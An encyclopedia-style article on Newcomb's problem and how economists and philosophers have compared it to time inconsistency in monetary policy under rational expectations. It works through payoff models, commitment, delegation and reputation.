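# Government policy under rational expectations as a Newcomb problem

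## Newcomb's problem and the predictable government

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A person must choose between two options after a reliable predictor has acted on a forecast of that choice, and two familiar ways of reasoning lead to opposite answers. In 1982 the economists Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter argued that a government whose policy the public foresees faces a choice with the same structure. Macroeconomists, who study inflation, employment and output across a whole country, had already worked out the government's difficulty without using the puzzle.

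### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969. Five years later, Martin Gardner devoted his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's restatement of the problem and comments on readers' letters.

In Nozick's story, a Being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, sets two boxes before you. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the second box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). If the Being predicted that you would one-box, it put the million in the second box. If it predicted that you would two-box or choose at random, such as by tossing a coin, it left that box empty. You choose after the Being has made its prediction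 and either filled the box or left it empty, and you know all of this. Most later versions make the first box transparent. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that Nozick's original boxes were both opaque and that the change does not affect the structure of the case.

| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing | The predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
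| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument supports taking both boxes. The million is either in the second box or not, and your choice can't change that. If it is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing brings $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing brings nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off taking both. Nozick imagines that the far side of the second box is glass and that someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever that person sees inside, he can tell that you would gain by taking both.

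The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability given that choice. Schmidtz and Wright calculate this for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time. One-boxing has an expected value of $900,000. Two-boxing has a one-in-ten chance of $1,001,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of $1,000, which gives an expected value of $101,000.

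One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing even if the predictor is right only slightly more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Let c be the probability that the prediction is right, and assume it is the same whichever choice you make. One-boxing is then worth c × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000. The first is larger whenever c is above 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this cutoff themselves and saw no further problem.

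The figure rests on two assumptions. Nozick noted that it treats each extra dollar as worth the same as the last, and that the cutoff moves if the chooser values money differently. The second assumption, which MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* makes explicit, is that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. A good overall record does not guarantee this. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time, yet his second box is always empty and one-boxing earns nothing. The argument requires the million to be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by more than 0.1 percentage points.

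### Evidence and effects

Proponents of the dominance argument expect to walk away with only $1,000, and they still hold that two-boxing is right. Nozick defended the principle behind their view with a story about a man who knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency toward scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because choosing the university would be a sign that he carries the gene. The choice is evidence about who his father was, but it cannot change that fact. On Nozick's view, an act must influence the state, not merely correlate with it, before dominance can be set aside. But he cautioned that anyone who offers a clear case as a guide to an unclear one must also explain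 why the second is less clear, and that the explanation must not itself be a reason for deciding the two cases differently.

Philosophers have since built two general theories around this disagreement. Followers of evidential decision theory choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome. They use the probability of a full box *given* each choice, as in the calculation above, and take one box. Followers of causal decision theory choose the act whose expected effects are best. They hold that the choice has no effect on the contents, so they use a single probability of a full box, q, for both options. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, so they take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy, which is producing a good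 outcome, and auspiciousness, which is producing a sign of one.

The usual complaint against two-boxers is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that this odd problem rewards irrationality, but that the reward does not make the irrational act rational. Neither side has won the argument. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest rejected the problem or proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards one, while nearly as many as chose one box gave some other answer.

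Several of Nozick's correspondents said their choice would depend on when the Being made its prediction. If it had yet to predict when they began thinking, they would try to settle on one-boxing, so that the Being could take their decision into account. If it had predicted before they ever heard of the problem, they would take both boxes. A causal decision theorist can largely agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, since the disposition prompts the favourable prediction, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational once the box is full. Economists faced much the same problem in the 1970s, when they began to ask what happens to economic policy if people can anticipate it.

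### Rational expectations

Workers, firms and lenders must guess future prices before they sign contracts. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that their expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". His first example was a market in which producers must decide how much to make before they know the selling price. If an economist's model forecast that price better than the producers did, anyone with the model could profit by speculating or selling forecasts. This opportunity disappears only when the producers' expectations, taken together, match the model.

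The assumption of rational expectations is that people forecast with all available information, including a correct model of the economy and of policy, and so make no *systematic* errors, meaning that they will often be wrong but will not keep erring in the same direction. Sargent, in *Rational Expectations*, illustrates this with Lincoln's remark that you cannot fool all of the people all of the time. Muth did not suppose that business people solve equations, forecast perfectly or all agree.

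This mattered for policy because economists had long attributed the link between high inflation and low unemployment to mistaken forecasts. Nelson (1978) explains the mechanism in *Rational Expectations*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In a recession, the government spends more than it collects in taxes and creates money to cover the gap, which raises prices. Workers have already agreed to their wages, so firms can sell at the new prices while paying the old wages, and they hire more labour to profit from the difference. The workers end up supplying more labour for a wage that buys less. If they had foreseen the rise in prices, they would have bargained for higher pay at the start and firms would have had no extra profit to gain by hiring, so only the unexpected part of inflation raises employment.

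Robert Lucas built rational expectations into a model of the business cycle in 1972, and Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace, then advisers to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, worked out the implications for governments. If forecast errors are unpredictable, a government cannot cause them systematically, so a regular policy of fighting recessions with inflation will produce only inflation. Sargent limits this result to policies that work solely by causing forecast errors, since a policy that changes people's incentives can have effects even when everyone foresees it.

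Defenders of the older view could reply that unions often fixed wages for as long as three years, so prices could rise faster than wages in the meantime. Nelson answers that contracts come up for renewal. Workers who have lost out to unexpected inflation can then insist on shorter contracts or on clauses tying pay to the cost of living, and the share of workers with such clauses was growing. This is a good argument against trying to surprise workers with inflation indefinitely, but a weaker one against doing it once, after the contracts are signed, when a government has a real temptation to try.

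### Plans that a government will not want to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) asked what follows when the public understands the temptation. Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will build no dams or levees there, and if people believed this they would live elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the best thing to do is to protect them, even though that is expensive. People know the government will see it this way, so they build houses there, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The announcement fails even though the government meant well and made no error.

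Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott trace it to the effect that later policy has on earlier decisions through people's expectations. What the government will do next year affects what people do this year, but once next year arrives, those decisions have already been made, and a government choosing afresh has no reason to consider its influence on them.

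Discretion is the name for choosing in that way, afresh at each date, with the public's expectations already formed. Commitment means fixing policy in advance so that the government cannot change it once expectations have formed. On the flood plain, a law against building would spare the government the choice altogether. Patents are a case where most people already see the point. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone use it freely, but hardly anybody proposes to decide the matter invention by invention, because inventors would then expect no reward. Legislators ask instead how long a patent should last, and hold to the answer. (Kydland and Prescott's own vocabulary can mislead here. They call a policy "consistent" if it is the best available at each date given what has already happened, so in their terms the consistent policy is the one that ends with houses and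 dams.)

Their main case is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its normal level, the "natural rate", only when inflation is higher than people expected. They also assume that society likes stable prices and low unemployment, and that the government has the same preferences. If everyone expected stable prices, a little inflation would do little harm and would put people to work, so a government with discretion would create some. The public can follow this reasoning too, so it does not expect stable prices. Expected inflation settles at the rate where the harm from any more inflation would just cancel the gain in jobs. The government then produces the inflation that people expected.

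This is an equilibrium, meaning that each party does its best given the other's behaviour and that the expectations prove right. It is also a poor result, because inflation is high and unemployment is no lower than it would have been if the government had committed itself to stable prices.

In Kydland and Prescott's account, a government does worse with discretion than under a fixed rule, even though it considers the whole future at every step and knows how strongly and how soon its measures will work. Milton Friedman's 1948 argument for fixed rules relied on governments lacking that knowledge.

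The argument relies on the public's ability to forecast, and Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that economists still disputed whether forecasts are rational. One survey of firms had found forecast errors that were systematically related to past sales. Kydland and Prescott replied that the survey measures might be biased, and that forecasters who now knew of the pattern would correct for it. The second half of that reply assumes much of what is in dispute. But their case against discretion requires only that people have some idea of how policymakers will respond as conditions change, not perfect foresight. They held that even partial predictability made choosing the best policy date by date the wrong method.

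## The 1982 argument and Broome's restatement

A government that sets policy after people have formed their expectations is in much the same position as someone choosing between boxes that a predictor has already filled. *Rational expectations of government policy* (Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter, 1982) drew this comparison in the *Southern Economic Journal* and related it to the problem that Kydland and Prescott had described five years earlier. In the essay *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, the monetary economist Halperin reads the article as claiming that a central bank's difficulty is "literally, isomorphic" to Newcomb's problem, so that changing the labels turns one into the other. *An economic Newcomb problem* (Broome, 1989) restated the argument for philosophers, using the money supply as the example.

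### Expectations in place of boxes

The chooser in Broome's example is a government deciding whether to increase the money supply. The predictor is the public, made up of many workers, employers and lenders who forecast policy for their own purposes, not to reward or punish the government. By the time the government acts, they have written their forecasts into contracts, which determine what each policy can achieve. An expectation of restraint corresponds to the full opaque box, and an expectation of expansion to the empty one. Restraint corresponds to one-boxing and expansion to two-boxing.

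Nozick simply stipulated that his Being had an excellent record. In the economic case, the assumption of rational expectations does that job.

The result of each policy depends on whether people expected it. Expansion raises employment if it is a surprise and causes only inflation if it is expected. Restraint changes nothing if it is expected. If it is a surprise, it causes a recession, the worst of the four outcomes, because employers have agreed to wages they can afford only if prices rise.

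| Rank for the chooser | Newcomb's problem | Broome's example |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Two-boxing when the predictor foresaw one-boxing ($1,001,000) | Unexpected expansion (more employment) |
| Second | One-boxing, as foreseen ($1,000,000) | Expected restraint (no change) |
| Third | Two-boxing, as foreseen ($1,000) | Expected expansion (inflation) |
| Worst | One-boxing when the predictor foresaw two-boxing ($0) | Unexpected restraint (recession) |

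Both familiar arguments about Newcomb's problem apply here. An adviser who favours expansion can argue that people have already formed their expectations. If they expect restraint, expansion will bring more jobs instead of no change, and if they expect expansion, it will bring only inflation instead of a recession. An adviser who favours restraint can reply that people will have foreseen whichever policy the government adopts, so neither the extra jobs nor the recession will occur, and the real choice is between no change and inflation.

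The public can follow the first adviser's argument too, so a government that accepts it ends up with its third choice. This outcome is the poor equilibrium in Kydland and Prescott's inflation example. The government would have secured its second choice if it had committed to restraint.

Halperin concludes from the matching ranks that the two problems are "completely equivalent". They are equivalent for any argument that uses only the order of the outcomes. The dominance argument is one, since it compares the two policies under each expectation separately. The case for one-boxing against a perfect predictor is another, since it needs only the second outcome to be better than the third. When the predictor sometimes errs, the case for one-boxing depends on how far apart the outcomes are, which a ranking doesn't measure.

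### A model with numbers

A model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, since then a textbook standard, can supply the distances. It is later than the article by Frydman and colleagues and is not their own. The government's payoff is

b(π − πe) − aπ²/2

where π is inflation and πe is the inflation that people expected. The first term is the gain from surprise: each point of unexpected inflation is worth b to the government, because it raises employment. The second term is the harm that inflation does whether or not people foresaw it. The number a sets the scale of that harm, and squaring π makes high inflation disproportionately costly.

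The same payoff can be rearranged as

b²/2a − bπe − (a/2)(π − b/a)²

The first term is a constant. The second depends only on what people expected, which the government can no longer change. Only the third depends on the government's choice, and it is a penalty that is zero when π = b/a. So inflation of b/a is best whatever πe is, which is the dominance argument in algebra.

If the government instead had to pick a rate that everyone would foresee, π and πe would be equal and there would be no gain from surprise. The payoff would then be −aπ²/2, which is highest at zero inflation. Restraint here means zero inflation, and expansion means inflation of b/a. With a = 1 and b = 4, expansion is 4 per cent inflation, and the payoffs are as follows.

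| | People expected restraint (πe = 0) | People expected expansion (πe = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint (π = 0) | 0 | −16 |
| Expansion (π = 4) | 8 | −8 |

Unexpected expansion brings a gain of 16 from the surprise and a harm of 8 from the inflation, for a payoff of 8. When people expect the expansion, only the harm remains, and the payoff is −8. Expected restraint has a payoff of 0. Unexpected restraint avoids the harm, but inflation is four points lower than people had planned for, which brings a loss of 16. Ordered by payoff, the four outcomes match Broome's ranking.

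In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, and a favourable prediction is worth $1 million, a thousand times as much. In the government's problem, expansion adds 8 whatever people expected, and a favourable expectation is worth 16, only twice as much. Relative to what is at stake, the government has far more reason to expand than Newcomb's chooser has to take both boxes.

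### How accurate the public has to be

Suppose the public forecasts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the government chooses. On the evidential calculation, restraint is worth q × second + (1 − q) × worst, and expansion is worth q × third + (1 − q) × best. Restraint comes out ahead when q × (second − third) is greater than (1 − q) × (best − worst), which is to say when

q > (best − worst) / [(best − worst) + (second − third)]

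In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05 per cent. In the inflation model, the best payoff exceeds the worst by 24 and the second-best exceeds the third by 8, so restraint has the higher expected value if the public's accuracy exceeds 24/32, or 75 per cent. If the public is right nine times in ten, restraint has an expected value of −1.6 and expansion has one of −6.4. If it is right six times in ten, restraint has an expected value of −6.4 and expansion has one of −1.6. A follower of causal decision theory chooses expansion regardless of the public's accuracy, because expansion is worth 8 more than restraint at any fixed probability of either expectation.

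The 75 per cent threshold does not depend on the values of a and b, because all four payoffs are multiples of b²/a (a half, zero, minus a half and minus one), which cancels out. It does depend on the model's assumption that a point of inflation below expectations is exactly as bad as a point above them is good. A government that considered an unexpected recession worse than this, at −40, would rank the outcomes the same way, but the threshold would rise to 86 per cent because a worse recession makes restraint riskier.

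In the model, restraint has the higher expected value only if the probability that the public is right about restraint and the probability that it is right about expansion add up to more than 150 per cent. As in Newcomb's problem, overall accuracy is not enough to establish this.

Calling an inflation forecast right or wrong is also somewhat artificial. Milton Friedman once described a period of about five years in which the futures price of the Mexican peso stood below its current price, and everyone who bet on a fall lost money. Each year there had been one chance in four that the peso would lose half its value, so a discount of 12.5 per cent was a reasonable forecast even though it was wrong every time. In the same way, people who see one chance in four of expansion will expect 1 per cent inflation, a figure that neither policy will produce. The calculation still works because the payoff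 in the model changes in proportion to πe. We can read q as the average probability people gave to the policy the government went on to choose.

A real government can also choose rates between 0 and 4 per cent. Suppose each extra point of inflation it chooses is a sign that people had expected r points more. Evidential decision theory then recommends inflation of (1 − r)b/a, which is zero if expectations track policy perfectly and b/a if they do not track it at all. Accuracy of 75 per cent in the two-policy case corresponds to r = 0.5. The best rate is then 2 per cent, halfway between restraint and expansion, which is why neither of those has the advantage at that point. With partial accuracy, the theory therefore recommends a rate between zero and b/a, and the sharp threshold disappears.

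### O'Driscoll's earlier essay

One of the three authors, O'Driscoll (1979), had already questioned whether people can forecast policy so well. His chapter in *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium* does not mention Newcomb, though Frydman commented on drafts. It discusses a "policy conundrum" in the work of Sargent and Wallace. If people's forecasts allow for everything relevant about policy, including the chance that the government will adopt a proposed reform, an economist who recommends the reform seems to have nothing left to change. Wages and prices already reflect how likely the advice is to succeed. Sargent and Wallace thought this came close to "ruling out freedom for the policy maker". Newcomb's chooser faces a similar difficulty, because the Being has already allowed for the outcome of his deliberation.

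O'Driscoll thought the assumption behind the conundrum too strong. Taken strictly, it means outsiders know how likely a policy is as well as the people who will decide on it. He replied that either I know better than you what I am going to do, or the word "I" has lost its meaning. This argument is weak when applied to governments, because policy comes out of committees, elections and lobbying, and an experienced observer may well forecast a minister's decision better than the minister can.

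His other objections are harder to answer. Trained economists disagree about how money affects the economy, so it is odd to suppose that business people have settled on the correct theory. And in models with rational expectations, people have already learned how policy works, with no explanation of how they learned it or how long it took. People's forecasts might be poor for some time after a change of government.

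He did accept that people learn *something* about what the authorities do, and that policies then stop working as they used to. In the model, this means q is above 50 per cent, but not necessarily as high as 75. A modest ability to predict is enough to make the evidential case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it may not be enough to make the case for restraint here, because the stakes are different.

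In the chapter, O'Driscoll also asked why governments go on creating money if no regular policy can affect employment. He briefly considered whether policymakers are the only irrational people in the economy, and then looked to politics, where new money pays for favours to particular groups of voters. Richard Wagner, whose comment follows the chapter, added that monetary expansion would still shift wealth towards whoever received the new money, even if it had no other real effect. The Newcomb comparison suggests a different explanation, already present in Kydland and Prescott's inflation example. Expansion is the dominant choice, so a well-meaning government that reasons as a two-boxer does will expand the money supply even though it fools nobody.

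The political explanation could also change the ranking of the outcomes. A government that values the favours more than it minds the inflation will prefer expected expansion to expected restraint. The second and third outcomes then swap places, both arguments recommend expansion, and the case is no longer a Newcomb problem. Broome's example therefore requires a government that prefers stable prices.

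### Reception

Few people took up the comparison. Halperin calls the 1982 article "fairly obscure" and believes it was the first to treat Newcomb's problem as one of time inconsistency, though he allows that there may be earlier work. He finds Broome's version clearer but "nearly uncited", even though Broome claimed that the theory of rational expectations "provides a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". O'Driscoll later wrote about mutual forecasting more generally. O'Driscoll and Rizzo's *Austrian Economics Re-Examined*, a 2015 expansion of a 1985 book, lists the 1982 article in its bibliography and discusses cases like that of Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what the other expects and further information only prolongs the guessing. (Broome's government does not face this difficulty, because expansion gives it a better result whatever people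 expect.) Grafstein's *Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem* (2018) cites both papers in a chapter on political and economic decisions by people whose behaviour is interdependent.

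## The view that it is a problem of commitment

Economists know how to analyse a government that wants to be trusted and, once trusted, wants to exploit that trust. In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin argues that the same analysis resolves Newcomb's problem without a new theory of rational choice. On his view, whether you should take one box or two depends on when you are deciding.

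### One question at two times

Halperin asks his readers to imagine being teleported above the clouds, where the boxes are already in front of them and they make a single choice that has no bearing on any later one. In this case he accepts the dominance argument that anyone who takes only one box gives up money for nothing.

Suppose the predictor has not yet acted and you can bind yourself to a choice. You should bind yourself to taking one box, because otherwise the predictor will predict that you will take both. Likewise, a government should bind itself to low inflation before people sign their contracts, and an unbound government should adopt an expansionary policy once they have signed.

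Halperin thinks the puzzle seems deep because people slip from one moment to the other while describing it. In his view, one-boxers leave richer only if they could commit themselves beforehand or expect to play again. He finds a similar slip in work on "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's. Such programs can cooperate where ordinary players would not, but only because nobody may rewrite a program after submitting it, which is a form of commitment. Described as charitably as he can, the search for new decision theories is an attempt to find one immune to time inconsistency, which he calls "a fool's errand".

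Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, also trace the puzzle to an ambiguity, but a different one. They argue that the two recommendations rest on different assumptions about the probabilistic link between the choice and the prediction.

### If the box can still be refilled

Halperin's opaque box is certain to be sealed by the time you choose. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, considers a chooser who is not sure of that. The predictor, who cares only about being right, first puts $1 million or nothing in the opaque box. The chooser, who can't see which, takes one box or both. The chooser believes that, with probability p, the predictor can then observe the choice and change the contents before the box is opened.

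Weber works backwards from the end. A predictor who gets a second turn will fill the box for a one-boxer and empty it for a two-boxer. Let r be the visible sum, R the million and x the amount first placed in the opaque box. The expected payoffs are

one-boxing: (1 − p)x + pR

two-boxing: r + (1 − p)x

The term containing x is the same in both lines, so the chooser can compare them without guessing what the predictor did. One-boxing is at least as good if p ≥ r/R, and r/R is 0.1 per cent with the usual sums. A predictor who knows p can do the same calculation, fill the box or leave it empty accordingly, and be right every time, even with no record of past success. If choosers' beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, even a predictor who knew nothing about p could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always forecasting one-boxing.

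This may explain some of one-boxing's appeal, since few people could be 99.9 per cent sure that a box offered by such a strange being was really sealed. But it does not settle the original dispute, because p is zero in Nozick's story, and Weber's chooser then takes both boxes. If a chooser thinks the predictor may look and refill the box, they think their choice may *affect* its contents, and a causal decision theorist will take one box because of that possible effect.

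The inflation model has a much higher threshold. Suppose that, with probability p, people can revise their expectations after seeing the policy, perhaps because wage contracts reopen before firms have hired anyone. If people first expected restraint, restraint is worth 0 and expansion is worth 8(1 − p) − 8p, or 8 − 16p. If they first expected expansion, restraint is worth −16(1 − p) and expansion is worth −8. In both cases restraint is at least as good as expansion when p is at least one half. Expansion adds 8 and a favourable expectation is worth 16, so the threshold is again r/R. A government free to choose any rate would choose 4(1 − p) per cent, which falls steadily as revision becomes more likely.

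The two comparisons give the same result only because the model is symmetric. If an unexpected recession were worth −40 instead of −16, restraint would be the better choice for p above one half when people first expected restraint, but only for p above 0.8 when they first expected expansion. For any p between these values, the government would do whatever people had expected, so either expectation would be correct.

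Weber also finds two thresholds when the chooser is not neutral about risk. In some range of p, a chooser who likes risk would take both boxes if he thought the predictor had filled the opaque one, and only the opaque box if he thought it was empty. The predictor may therefore be wrong whether or not it fills the box.

In his closing discussion, Weber suggests that p measures how committed the *predictor* is. At p = 0 the first filling of the box is final, and at p = 1 it does not bind the predictor at all. The chooser benefits from the predictor's lack of commitment. Weber compares this to a monopolist selling durable goods, who would like to promise never to cut the price. The sooner the monopolist can change the price, the less the promise is worth, which benefits the buyers.

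In the monetary case, the public is the predictor, and it commits itself through contracts. A three-year wage agreement gives the government three years to exploit it. Shorter agreements and cost-of-living clauses, which Nelson described as the workers' natural defence, raise p and so weaken the government's reason to inflate. *Rules versus Discretion* (Barro 1984) makes a similar point about public debt. Surprise inflation reduces the real value of what the government owes, so linking the debt to prices removes part of the temptation and should lower inflation.

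### An option worth losing

A government can also escape the problem by losing the power to expand. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos 1996) compares Newcomb's chooser with an executioner who wants to surprise a prisoner as much as possible. The executioner could do this by committing himself to a randomly chosen date. But because he remains free to change his mind, and the prisoner takes this into account, he cannot surprise the prisoner at all.

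Geanakoplos treats both puzzles as examples of the familiar result in game theory that an extra attractive option can leave a player worse off, even if it is dominant. If Newcomb's chooser could take only the opaque box, the predictor would expect one-boxing and fill it. The offer of both boxes costs the chooser nearly a million dollars. In the inflation model, a government gets 0 if it cannot expand and −8 if it can. Geanakoplos uses psychological games, an extension of game theory in which payoffs may depend on people's beliefs as well as their actions.

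Even if a government with discretion takes the same action that a rule would have imposed, it cannot count on the public having the same expectations as under the rule. According to the survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion nonetheless seemed to economists to dominate rules until 1977, because a government with discretion could adopt any policy that a rule would have imposed.

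### Rules, delegation and reputation

Barro describes a rule as a binding contract about future policy, and discretion as the special case in which the contract restricts nothing. He argues that a well-meaning government needs a rule as much as a bad one does, and perhaps more, because breaking its promise would look good to everyone at the time.

Policy rules are hard to enforce. The United States had a Gold Standard Act, but in 1933 the Act did not protect people who held gold or had written contracts in it. Barro sees a case for allowing higher inflation in wartime, but the public may find it hard to tell a legitimate exception from cheating, and governments will be inclined to claim emergencies. He therefore favours simple rules, with exceptions only for well-defined events such as major wars.

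A government can instead hand the decision to someone with different preferences. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff 1985) shows that society may gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the model, inflation under discretion is b/a. If society's a is 1 and the banker's is 4, the banker chooses 1 per cent instead of 4, and society's payoff rises from −8 to −0.5. This simple model omits a drawback, which is that such a banker lets employment vary too much when there are large supply shocks. The ideal weight on inflation is therefore large but finite.

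*Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes changing the banker's inflation target but not the weights. The target should be the best inflation rate for society minus the excess that discretion produces. In the model, this target is −4 per cent. The banker aims at −4 but is tempted upwards by 4 points, so inflation is zero. This matches the result of the best rule without the extra variation in employment, provided that unemployment in one period does not carry over into the next.

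The chooser in Newcomb's problem could do something similar by sending a delegate who has no use for $1,000, and who would therefore take one box without being bound to do so. But the chooser would have to be unable to dismiss the delegate once the box was full, just as a government must be unable to overrule its central bank once people have signed their contracts. Delegation still requires a commitment, though perhaps one that is easier to keep.

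Reputation can restrain a government that has made no formal commitment. Suppose the government faces the same problem every year and values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff now. If people expect restraint, a surprise expansion gains the government 8 once. If they then expect expansion for ever, the government loses 8 in every later year, which is worth 8d/(1 − d) today. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if d is at least one half. If people expect expansion for only one year after a surprise, the loss is too small to sustain zero inflation. The lowest rate the government can sustain is then 4(1 − d)/(1 + d) per cent, which is about 0.2 per cent when d is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent when d is 0.5.

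Barro and Gordon get intermediate results of this kind in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*. The results are closer to discretion the more heavily the government discounts the future. But people may punish a lapse for one year or forever, and rational expectations alone do not determine which. Barro regards this as a general weakness of reputation. The government can have a reason to confirm any of several patterns of belief, and it is unclear how an economy would settle on the best one.

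The public must also be able to see what the government did. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, compares a central bank that fixes an exchange rate, which everyone can observe, with one that sets the growth rate of money, which people in her model must infer from inflation. Inflation moves partly for reasons outside the bank's control, so a bank that sets money growth sometimes loses the public's trust despite doing nothing wrong.

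The argument from repetition has a parallel in the literature on Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (Schmidt-Petri 2005) starts from David Lewis's argument that the problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating. By standard results, it is then rational to take one box if the problem will recur indefinitely and both boxes if it occurs once. Schmidt-Petri holds that Nozick's description fits either case, which would explain why both answers seem plausible. But in the repeated case each choice influences later predictions, so a causal decision theorist can accept the result and still take both boxes when the choice occurs only once.

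### The chooser who is not bound

Two-boxers do not object to commitment. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to taking one box if you can do so before the prediction. But binding, as he understands it, turns your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything when the boxes arrive. We therefore cannot infer from the advantages of being bound what someone who is still free to decide should do.

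Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that a problem in which you can bind yourself is a different problem, because it contains more options. Telling people who cannot bind themselves that they would be fine if they could does not help them. He also describes a predictor who acts before the chooser is born, so that no act of binding could influence the prediction. The two decision theories still disagree about how many boxes to take in that case.

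Halperin says that a chooser who is not bound by a commitment should take both boxes, because the atoms in the box cannot change. This is the dominance argument again, and calling it standard theory does not strengthen it. Meacham writes expected utility as a single formula in which evidential and causal decision theory use different probabilities, so an instruction to maximise expected utility does not determine which theory to use. Economists who model discretion assume that the government treats expectations as given, so their models assume the causal answer and cannot be evidence for it.

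Halperin also advises his readers to commit now to taking one box, in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz answers this advice with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing which case is more likely. A reader of Schwarz's essay replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. The objection is weaker for a government than for Halperin's readers, because a government knows which problem it faces.

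Halperin briefly extends his argument to artificial intelligence, writing that an AI can decide Newcomb's problem the way the Federal Reserve decides monetary policy. He argues that designers should work on rules and incentives that make the socially best act in every agent's interest, rather than look for a decision procedure that is never time-inconsistent. One commenter replied that a designer is always deciding beforehand and so, on Halperin's own advice, should want the system to take one box. The commenter added that the designer must still choose a general procedure that will do so when the time comes, and thought that a program that simply picks the act with the highest estimated utility would fail. Another commenter asked why it would fail, since the program could estimate the contents of the box separately for each choice.

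## The view that it is a true Newcomb choice, and doubts about the comparison

Halperin thinks a government that has not bound itself by the time people sign their contracts should expand. Other writers think it can still rationally choose restraint, even without a law or conservative central banker to enforce it, because people who forecast well will have expected it to do so.

### Restraint without a commitment

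Evidential decision theory supports restraint if the forecasts are good enough, because restraint is then evidence that people expected it. The political scientist Robert Grafstein, who wrote the chapter *Newcomb's Problem is Everyone's Problem* in the collection *Newcomb's Problem* (Ahmed 2018), had already published an evidential theory of voter turnout in 1991. A single vote almost never decides an election, but a citizen who votes has evidence that like-minded people will vote too, and together they may well decide it.

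This argument doesn't apply directly to a government. Similar voters act alike because they respond to the same considerations, but a cabinet and the people who sign wage contracts have different jobs and want different things. The cabinet's actions are evidence of what those people expected only if they are good at predicting what cabinets do.

Logical decision theory, which a small group of mostly computer scientists developed, supports restraint without treating it as evidence of what the public expected. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes an agent that asks which output of its own reasoning would have the best results. If other people have forecast the agent's act by following the same reasoning, their forecasts count among those results, even though the act does not cause them.

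Arbital's example from central banking is the bailout. A central bank gains today if investors believe that it will not rescue reckless banks. But investors know that when a large bank is about to fail, a rescue will look much the easier course, and the central bank will already have had the benefit of their earlier belief. Arbital compares this with Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift to town in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. A traveller who would see no reason to pay once safely in town cannot promise convincingly, so the driver leaves. Two-boxers often complain that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality for no good reason. That complaint is harder to make about the driver, who has an ordinary commercial motive.

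On reaching town, the traveller already knows that the driver predicted payment. Evidential decision theory then agrees with causal decision theory that he should keep the money, because paying would no longer be evidence about the prediction. A follower of logical decision theory pays anyway. Governments are partly in the traveller's position, since they can tell roughly how much inflation people expect from surveys, wage settlements and bond prices. To the extent that they know this, the opaque box is transparent, and evidential decision theory no longer favours restraint.

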